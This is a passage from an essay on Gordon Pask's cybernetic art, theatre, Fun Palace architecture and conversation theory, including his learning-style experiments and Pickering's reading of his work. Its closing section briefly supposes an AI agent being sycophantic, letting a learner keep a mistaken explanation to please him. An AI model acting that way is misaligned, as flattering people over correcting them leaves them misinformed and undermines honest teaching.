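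The fate of the original figures is unclear. Much of the exhibition travelled to Washington and San Francisco, according to Colloquy of Mobiles' *History*, but Pangaro and McLeish could not confirm that the Colloquy went with it. Pask's elder daughter remembers playing with the female forms in the back garden after the show closed, though these may have been rejected test models.

### A theatre with a vote

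In 1964 Pask wrote a proposal for a "cybernetic theatre" with Joan Littlewood, director of the Theatre Workshop company, and her partner Jerry Raffles. He thought applause and early departures were too crude as feedback. *Gordon Pask's 'Cybernetic Theatre'* (Werner, 2018) describes a two-stage plan, beginning with two actors and an audience of 50 to 100. The full system would serve 550 to 750 people, or even 1,200, and would fit into any existing theatre.

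Each spectator would press a button to identify with one of two characters. Pask's examples were a foppish but intelligent young man with socialist leanings and a woman obsessed with cars who thought she could sing. Headphones would play the chosen character's private thoughts, which the actors had voiced during rehearsals. At set points, spectators would signal which action their character should take. Relays would store each spectator's choice of character and combine the spectators' preferences. "Interpreters" behind the stage would then pass the result to the actor by hand signal or radio.

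Pask estimated that people were satisfied if they could express a preference about every two and a half minutes. He took the figure from recorded conversations and admitted that the sample was "unduly small". A two-hour play would give 48 choices. If 750 spectators divided equally between the characters, each would have one vote in 375. A spectator could therefore be outvoted at every choice, unlike the musician at Musicolour, who had the whole machine to respond to. Pask saw the difficulty and tried to work out from his teaching machines how often a character should follow a spectator's choice. The project never got past a test phase, so he could not check his answer with an audience.

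### The Fun Palace

Littlewood wanted people to take part in theatre rather than just watch it, so she began planning the Fun Palace with the architect Cedric Price. Price designed an open steel frame 260 metres long, 114 metres deep and 50 metres high. Overhead cranes would move the walls, floors, stairs and ceilings as people found new uses for the place. Herdt describes the brochure in which Littlewood and Price appealed for donations. They invited visitors to learn to handle tools, dance, watch how other people made things work, or "try starting a riot or beginning a painting".

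Pask joined in 1963 and set up a Cybernetics Committee, whose minutes Price compared to books. He planned teaching machines for visitors, some apparently adapted from trainers he had developed for the US Air Force, and playgrounds based on systems that researchers had used with apes. He also designed the controls for the whole building. According to Pickering, these would get bored, as Musicolour did. The building would then change its behaviour to prompt its users to find new things to do, rather than simply fitting in with existing patterns of use.

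Pask drew his organisational plan in two diagrams in January 1965. Temizel (2025) combines them in *Can a project survive obsolescence?* because each leaves out something the other contains. Visitors would tell the system how they rated the activity they had just done in a particular space and what they chose to do next. One pattern-recognition device would process the ratings and another the choices. A program with its own memory would then match the activities people wanted to the available spaces, display the schedule, and start again with the next round of responses. It was to run on an IBM System/360 Model 30, the smallest in a new family of mainframes.

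If, for example, many visitors asked for dancing and earlier dancers had preferred the large hall to the gallery, the program would tend to put the dancing in the hall. But besides the ratings, it also had to keep two other quantities high, the use of the spaces and "mixing", both calculated from patterns of use across groups of spaces. A further measure, variety, could keep the surroundings novel enough to hold people's interest without making them unintelligible.

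Variety is the closest thing in the plan to boredom, and Temizel connects it with Musicolour, though he notes that Pask worked it out in less detail here. The variety measure was meant to keep visitors from getting bored, whereas in Musicolour the machine got bored. Pickering captures the building's intended effect on its users, but he makes the mechanism sound more like Musicolour's than it was.

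### Modified people

One of the diagrams has labels for "unmodified people" and "modified people". In other committee papers, Pask discussed using screens and communication channels to control visitors while entertaining them, and asked how much control the organisation should exert over the local population. Littlewood wrote to him in 1964 that the model for controlling such a population was the way a child matures. Critics have therefore called the project "a vast social control system" that treated people as data. Kim's *A Study on the Influence of Cybernetics in Architecture of Cedric Price* argues that cybernetics turned a theatre of people into an interactive machine, and its users into abstract data for an algorithm.

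Temizel replies that Pask used "control" in a narrower sense, to mean that the environment could learn from its users and work out new arrangements with them. He concludes that the system eliminated hierarchy, because the building and the users would each change the other's behaviour. Pickering likewise treats the building and its users as a set of homeostats, each adapting to the other until they reach an arrangement that suits both, at least for a time.

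Pickering answers the charge of control more directly when he discusses Cybersyn, Stafford Beer's system for managing the Chilean economy under Salvador Allende. He grants that its information flows could have served an authoritarian government. But Beer had specified that the levels of the organisation should be able to veto one another's proposals, and Pickering says the critics ignored this.

The same test gives a mixed result for the Fun Palace. Visitors could change the schedule. They could also walk out, a veto that workers or patients often lack. But Temizel describes no way for them to reject high utilisation or mixing as aims, or to change how the program calculated them. Feedback ran in both directions, but the hierarchy remained because the designers had decided what counted as success. Operators of SAKI, the keyboard trainer, were in a similar position.

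The label "modified people" was more than an unlucky choice of words. Pickering links the Fun Palace to a hope, which he traces to the French Situationists, that new kinds of space would produce new kinds of people, more open to experiment and to the unknown. He finds this attractive and the critics find it sinister, but both assume the building was meant to change its users. Their main disagreement is about whether visitors would have had enough say in the changes. The answer would depend on details such as who could see the data, who could rewrite the program, and whether people could use the place without giving it any information.

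The Fun Palace was never built, and Pickering acknowledges that the hope for new kinds of people "was never put to the test". In *Ontological Theatre* (2007), an essay on Pask's work in theatre, art and architecture, he argues that these projects are ontological theatre in two senses. They act out a picture of the world, and they are examples of how one might live if one accepted it. An unbuilt project can still act out the picture quite well. The Fun Palace drawings and minutes show that a building without a fixed purpose was a coherent idea, and that serious people could plan one in detail. They are much weaker as an example of how to live, since no visitor ever had to deal with a floor that moved or a schedule that kept changing.

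Pask's finished works give little reason to think his approach would have succeeded at a large scale. Musicolour held people's attention in a small club but lost it in a ballroom for thousands. If Dowson was right, gallery visitors could not follow even five mobiles. At the Fun Palace, a crowd would have had to interact with a building of nearly three hectares.

### Pask among the architects

In his 1969 essay "The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics", Pask argued that a building makes sense only as part of a larger system that includes the people in it, so architects should design that system and not "just the bricks and mortar part". He called design the "control of control", meaning that designers should decide how a system regulates itself but leave much of it unspecified, so that it can develop with its users. Rosen finds that this idea had more effect in architecture than in the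 visual arts.

Documented contacts support this. Pask taught at the Architectural Association in London and at MIT. Nicholas Negroponte, who led MIT's Architecture Machine Group, published an introduction by Pask in *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975), and Werner lists the book among those in Pask's library. Pask also wrote the foreword to John Frazer's *An Evolutionary Architecture* (1995). Usman Haque, who had warned against mistaking Musicolour for disco lights, adapted the title of the 1969 essay for his own "The Architectural Relevance of Gordon Pask" (2007). These links show that architects working with computers knew Pask and took him seriously, but not how far his ideas changed any particular building.

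The Centre Pompidou, which opened in 1977, is the Fun Palace's most famous descendant, but it took little from Pask. Rosen says the Fun Palace's architecture decisively influenced Renzo Piano and Richard Rogers in their design. The influence she describes came from Price's structure, and she does not mention any use of Pask's controls.

Pask and Price collaborated again around 1986, on an entry for a competition to turn the Japanese industrial city of Kawasaki into an "information city". Pask designed a tower of masts and cables, about 60 metres high, holding up a mesh that represented the city and what was known about it. A computer animation of the mesh would change as Kawasaki did. He and Price seem to have worked separately, and they may not have submitted the entry. The jury received 213 proposals, and theirs was not among the fourteen it honoured.

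Temizel argues that the Fun Palace and the Kawasaki project have outlasted their computers because their value lay in the relationship they proposed between people and buildings. He thinks the Fun Palace's hardware would have been out of date by the mid-1970s. His argument is persuasive about the ideas, but it also helps that nobody ever had to maintain the machines. Price thought the Fun Palace belonged to its own time and place, and he meant the building to come down after ten years.

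## Conversation theory and Pickering's preference for performance

While Pask was working on the Fun Palace and the Colloquy, his company, System Research, was studying how people learn. In the 1960s he and his colleagues built CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment, which made students show that they understood each topic in a subject. INTUITION and THOUGHTSTICKER came later. Conversation theory grew out of this work. Bernard Scott, who had first come to System Research on a placement, helped set up the experiments, and Dionysius Kallikourdis worked on the formal side. Pask set out the theory in two books, published in 1975 and 1976. Pangaro (2016), in *Questions for Conversation Theory*, calls them "thick and prodigious" and regrets that so few people have read them.

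### Ideas and their carriers

Pask treated the participants in a conversation as coherent sets of ideas, which he called P-individuals (P for psychological). He called the body or machine that carries a P-individual an M-individual (M for mechanical). Someone torn over a decision may carry two P-individuals, and a school of thought may be a single P-individual carried by many people. A student alone at a machine can therefore hold a conversation. Pask (1976), in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, describes such a student as talking to himself under restrictions that the device imposes. Pangaro remembers Pask insisting at every opportunity that brains are merely the medium in which concepts live, much as our intestines exist for *E. coli*.

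Pask defined a concept as a procedure for bringing about a relation between topics, and a memory as a procedure for reproducing the concept. So having the concept of a circle means being able to produce one, at least in thought. An entailment mesh is a map of how topics depend on each other. In Pangaro's example, the topics are circle, compass and plane, and each follows from the other two. A compass used on a plane draws a circle, and anyone who understands circles and planes can work out what a compass has to do.

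Pask used teachback, in which the learner explains a topic back to the teacher, to test whether the learner understood it. Besides answering correctly, the learner had to give an explanation, showing how to produce the topic, and a derivation, showing how it follows from other topics.

In an invented exchange, Anna tells Ben that a circle is what you draw by holding one leg of a compass still and swinging the other around it on a flat sheet. Ben, a carpenter, explains it back as the face you get when you saw through a round pole. Anna compares this with what she meant and finds a fault, because a slanting cut leaves an oval. She asks Ben to put the compass on the sawn face and see whether the pencil can follow the edge all the way. He tries it and corrects his explanation to say that the cut has to go straight across. Ben then explains Anna's method back to her, and she explains his. Both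 can now make a circle either way and say what each method depends on.

Pask called this result an agreement over an understanding. In his notation, Anna started with a topic T made from P and Q, and Ben with a T made from R and S. They now share T\*, which either pair can produce. The asterisk shows that the shared topic differs from the one in either head, since each person has experiences of circles that the other lacks.

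Ranulph Glanville, a cybernetician who took his doctorate at Brunel, stresses that no meaning travels from one person to the other in such an exchange. Ben builds a meaning from Anna's words, and Anna builds another from his reply, each treating the other as a black box. She can compare only the meaning she started with and the one she ended with. If they are close enough, she concludes that Ben has understood.

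Glanville goes further and argues that a conversation needs no shared code to start, because people could only agree on a code by conversing. Pangaro, however, lists "at least an initial shared means for conveying meaning" among the elements of a conversation. Glanville's argument is a good account of how codes could first arise, but Pangaro's version describes ordinary conversations better, since Anna and Ben both spoke English before they started.

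The theory's boldest claim is that conversation conserves consciousness as physical processes conserve mass and energy. Pask used "consciousness" to mean shared awareness of an agreement. Pangaro explains that a conversation permanently changes its participants, even if they forget what they said. That may be true, but a conservation law in physics applies to a quantity that physicists can measure before and after a process. Pangaro offers no such measure for consciousness, so "conserved" seems to mean little more than "lasting".

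### Holists and serialists

In learning experiments, Pask's group found that when a machine required students to understand each topic, they settled into one of two strategies. Serialists pursued one goal at a time and moved on only when they were certain of the current topic. Holists worked on several topics at once and took in information from all of them.

The team often taught students to classify imaginary animals called Gandlemullers, which had the advantage that nobody could have studied them before. A serialist might ask whether Gandlers had "sprongs", while a holist might ask how the number of kinds with mounds compared with another group. Some holists made up categories. One remembered the animals discovered first as gentle and the later ones as aggressive, although the material contained nothing about temperament or order of discovery. These inventions still helped the student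 keep track of real differences between the animals.

Outside such strict conditions the contrast was a matter of degree. Pask called students who leaned towards the holist approach comprehension learners. They were good at building descriptions and seeing how topics fitted together. Operation learners leaned the other way and were good at rules, methods and details. Versatile students could do both. Pask thought understanding anything required both a description and a procedure, so each kind of learner had a characteristic weakness. Comprehension learners were prone to "globetrotting", or relying on empty analogies. For example, they might say that a termites' nest is like an ant hill and an ant hill is like a city, without being able to say what they have in common. Operation learners were prone to "improvidence", or missing analogies that would have saved them work. The correlation between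 comprehension scores and globetrotting errors was only 0.30, but it was 0.57 among students who scored below 70 per cent on the test.

Pask's main experiment in the 1976 paper involved 62 students from two polytechnics. They first studied a subject freely, and the team classified them by how they went about it, rejecting the few who adopted no strategy at all. In later sessions they learned from programmed texts, some written for holists and others for serialists. Each student had one text that matched his or her style and another, on a different subject, that did not. The whole procedure took each student 20 to 24 hours. The second group of 30 students learned about the operon, a set of genes that a cell switches on and off together, and about probabilistic inference. These were their average percentage scores on the later tests, with between six and nine students behind each figure:

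| Learners | Subject | Matched text | Mismatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Operon | 92.0 | 35.3 |
| Operation | Probability | 98.0 | 32.8 |
| Comprehension | Operon | 92.9 | 38.8 |
| Comprehension | Probability | 93.7 | 43.0 |

In the first group, operation learners scored 90.9 per cent on the Gandlemullers with a matched text and 33.0 per cent with a mismatched one. That gap is about seven times the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the more variable set of scores. Differences this large are very unusual in research on teaching, and they justify caution as well as excitement. The same team devised the classification, the texts and the tests. The comparison also lacked a text written for neither style, so the gap could reflect especially good matched texts or especially bad mismatched ones.

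Pask's earlier results with CASTE suggest that much of the effect came from the harm done by mismatches. Students learning probability theory under a fixed strategy averaged 61 per cent when it matched their style and about 31 per cent when it did not, while students left to learn freely averaged 52 per cent. Students averaged 96 per cent, the best result, when CASTE kept adjusting to them by recommending suitable strategies and holding their uncertainty within limits. This continual adjustment, much the same principle as in the keyboard trainer SAKI, helped students far more than assigning them once to the right category.

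Teachback, in which students explain what they have learned, also did well. In the polytechnic experiment, some students did this, while others followed a similar procedure but only had to give correct responses. When the team retested operation learners on the Gandlemullers, those who had explained the material scored 99 per cent of their earlier mark, while the others scored 51 per cent. Pask noted that Marton and Säljö had reported a similar contrast between deep and surface processing.

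Later research has given less support to matching. In *Learning Strategies*, a doctoral thesis from New Zealand, Barbour (1993) tested Pask's ideas with questionnaires and with the BBC Domesday System, an electronic store of maps and images. Barbour found differences in how students preferred to learn and in how they actually learned, but the two hardly correlated. This seriously weakens the case for using questionnaires to assign students to teaching materials. It does less damage to Pask's own classification, which relied partly on watching students work, and Pask had already observed that some students favoured strategies they could not carry out. Barbour concluded that people do learn in different ways but left open whether matching helps them. Becta's *Learning styles*, a review for educators, describes research on learning styles in general as "conflicting and often methodologically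 flawed".

Barbour also doubted that a computer could contribute to a conversation as a person does, and sketched a proof that no procedure can decide whether a person and a machine have agreed. The sketch draws on the halting problem, the classic proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But such a proof only rules out a method that works in every case, and Anna just needed a check that was good enough for circles.

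### What the word "conversation" covers

*Conversation theory*, a 2001 paper, presents the theory as an approach to educational technology, covering topics such as course design and tutorial strategies. Pangaro and Glanville see it more broadly, as a general account of how separate minds reach an understanding. Both trace it back to Pask's machines and treat his light show, Musicolour, as an early step towards it. Pangaro writes that the theory came from making things before it came from "musings", and that Pask consciously intended Musicolour as a form of conversation. Glanville argues that the musician and Musicolour together formed a new whole, which produced something neither could have imagined alone.

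Pickering shows little interest in the conversation theory to which Pask's work led. The section headings in his chapter on Pask mention Musicolour, training machines, chemical threads, the theatre and the Fun Palace, but not conversation theory. A. M. Andrew, reviewing *The Cybernetic Brain* in *Kybernetes* in 2011, noticed the emphasis on theatre and art over the formal theory. He also warned that some of the people Pickering thanks might dislike Pickering's comments on second-order cybernetics, the later branch of the field that includes the observer in the system being studied. Pickering imagines its practitioners saying "now we do serious epistemology" and dismissing the old machines as a youthful phase.

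In his 2025 talk to the Cybernetics Society, Pickering put the complaint more bluntly. He said that since the 1970s material things had disappeared from cybernetics in favour of "humanist topics like management, governance, conversation, ethics". He blamed the pull of modernity, which the sociologist Bruno Latour described as the separation of people from things. As a small example, he cited the journal *Cybernetics and Human Knowing*, which makes a point of including art but chooses static paintings over works like Musicolour. He thinks this shift lost the field much of its public, noting that people once gave up their Saturday nights to hear Pask speak.

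"Conversation" is an odd item on that list, because Pickering himself uses the word for the kind of relationship he admires. The reviewer in *Cybernetics in Action* quotes his definition of it as a "reciprocally productive and open-ended exchange between two or more parties". The word is Pask's, and he was using it by 1961, when he wrote that an observer can make sense of a system by conversing with it as a student does with a teaching system. Pickering's own definition leaves out understanding, explanation and agreement, all of which Pask's theory requires.

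Musicolour fits Pickering's definition. It also meets Pangaro's minimum condition that something must change for at least one participant, since otherwise they are only exchanging messages. But Musicolour could not explain anything back to the pianist or derive one topic from another, so it understood nothing by the standard Pask applied to his students. The iron threads are an even clearer case because they had no topics.

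The experiments were less open-ended than the light show. Before a student sat down at CASTE, the team had mapped the subject and worked out what would count as explaining each topic. Students could choose their route and invent their own descriptions, but they could not change what probability theory was about. The conversations Pask measured therefore had a set syllabus, though he liked to say that conversations never end. That may be true in Pangaro's sense, that their effects continue in the participants.

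Still, Pickering's charge of humanism doesn't fit Pask's theory very well. Pask kept building machines to study conversation, and either a person or a machine could be an M-individual. In the diagram he drew for Nicholas Negroponte's *Soft Architecture Machines*, a human designer and a computer are partners with much the same structure. Pask's definition of a concept as a procedure also makes thinking a kind of doing. Glanville's participants, who interact without ever seeing inside each other, closely resemble a pair of homeostats.

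Pickering's main disagreement with conversation theory is over how much the physical material matters. If brains are merely the medium for concepts, any material that can run the procedure will do. Pickering is interested in what the material does by itself, as with the iron threads. A theory of shared understanding does little to explain that behavior, and Pickering's dance of agency is of little use for understanding why explaining a topic helps a student remember it.

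### Whose ontology?

Pickering began his account of cybernetics by looking for the common essence of what Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson had written. He now calls this a mad project, because each of them was doing something different. "I made up my own story of what they had in common," he told the society. The story includes only some of their work. He says the word "ontology" is absent from their writings because the subject was off limits in the twentieth century, when epistemology was in fashion.

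That would explain why Pask avoided the word, but it doesn't show that he held the idea, and one passage Glanville quotes from Pask's 1961 book, *An Approach to Cybernetics*, suggests he didn't. Pask writes there that the ultimate restriction on studying a system is "imposed by our own capabilities", and that observers have incomplete access to the black box. This places the limit in the observer, whereas Pickering places it in the world, which he takes to be always capable of surprising us. The two views often recommend the same behaviour, and both fit Pask's advice to study networks the way a natural historian would. But it is Pickering who moves from one view to the other, and the passage supports a second-order cybernetic reading at least as well as it supports his.

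Pickering defends the story on other grounds. He says it goes deeper than any of the writings he drew on, connects projects that otherwise look unrelated, and helps people think of new ones. His example is his latest book, *Acting with the World*, which looks at floods, wildfire control and farming. These are good reasons to use the idea, but they do not establish what Pask believed. The account is an illuminating history of Pask's machines but a seriously incomplete history of Pask himself, because he regarded conversation theory as a strict scientific theory and spent years on it.

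Pangaro (2021) makes a similar objection in *Sketches of a Needed Future*. He considers Pickering's treatment of Musicolour the most complete he has seen apart from Pask's own, and calls the book's narrative compelling. But he asks whether six British figures and an ontology of action can represent the whole field: "Where is second-order cybernetics and where is theory?" Pangaro has a stake in the answer because he has spent much of his career developing Pask's theory, but the question is fair.

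*Cybernetics in Action* raises a more philosophical objection, that Pickering opposes performance to representation too strictly, since there is rationality in doing and a theory need not reduce the world to a picture. Pickering concedes much of this when he replies to his interviewer that representation happens in the course of acting. The reviewer also finds his ontology vague, because he says relatively little about how performance changes what things are. Finally, the reviewer worries, as conversation theorists never would, that Pickering makes matter sound too much like a partner in dialogue when he describes action as always directed towards something else to which it must relate. On this view, Pickering is still working within the humanist topic of conversation and has extended it to things such as iron and ponds.

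Andrew, who was generally enthusiastic, doubted that cyberneticians alone deal with the unknown. Probability theory also deals with uncertainty, and a follower of Karl Popper treats every scientific theory as a hypothesis that may yet fail. Andrew granted that such methods mostly handle uncertain numbers within a fixed structure, whereas the structure itself may be uncertain. Pickering's claim is then narrower than his contrast between physics and cybernetics suggests, but probably stronger. Goodwin, in *Is the Network a Brain?*, admired the book and reported that Evgeny Morozov, who later interviewed Pickering, had called it "awful".

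### Conversation theory and AI agents

Some recent research on artificial intelligence uses conversation theory. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, survey work on people collaborating with AI agents and find no theory that unifies it. They propose their own conceptual framework, drawing on Pask for its account of how people and agents build knowledge, and extend his entailment meshes into "directed entailment nets". Theirs is a position paper and does not test Pask's theory.

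AI agents also raise a problem for Pask's criterion for understanding. A language model can explain what a circle is and derive it from other topics, so by that criterion it understands circles, contrary to what Barbour thought in 1993. Anyone unwilling to accept this needs a stricter test than teachback. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear, is a practical problem, and Wu and Or list it among their concerns. Anna and Ben reached an agreement because she noticed his mistake and said so. A sycophantic agent might have let Ben keep his slanting cut.

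Pask's design would make a reasonable experiment. One group could explain each topic back to an AI agent that challenges their mistakes, while another group only answers the agent's questions. Researchers could then compare what each group remembered two weeks later.
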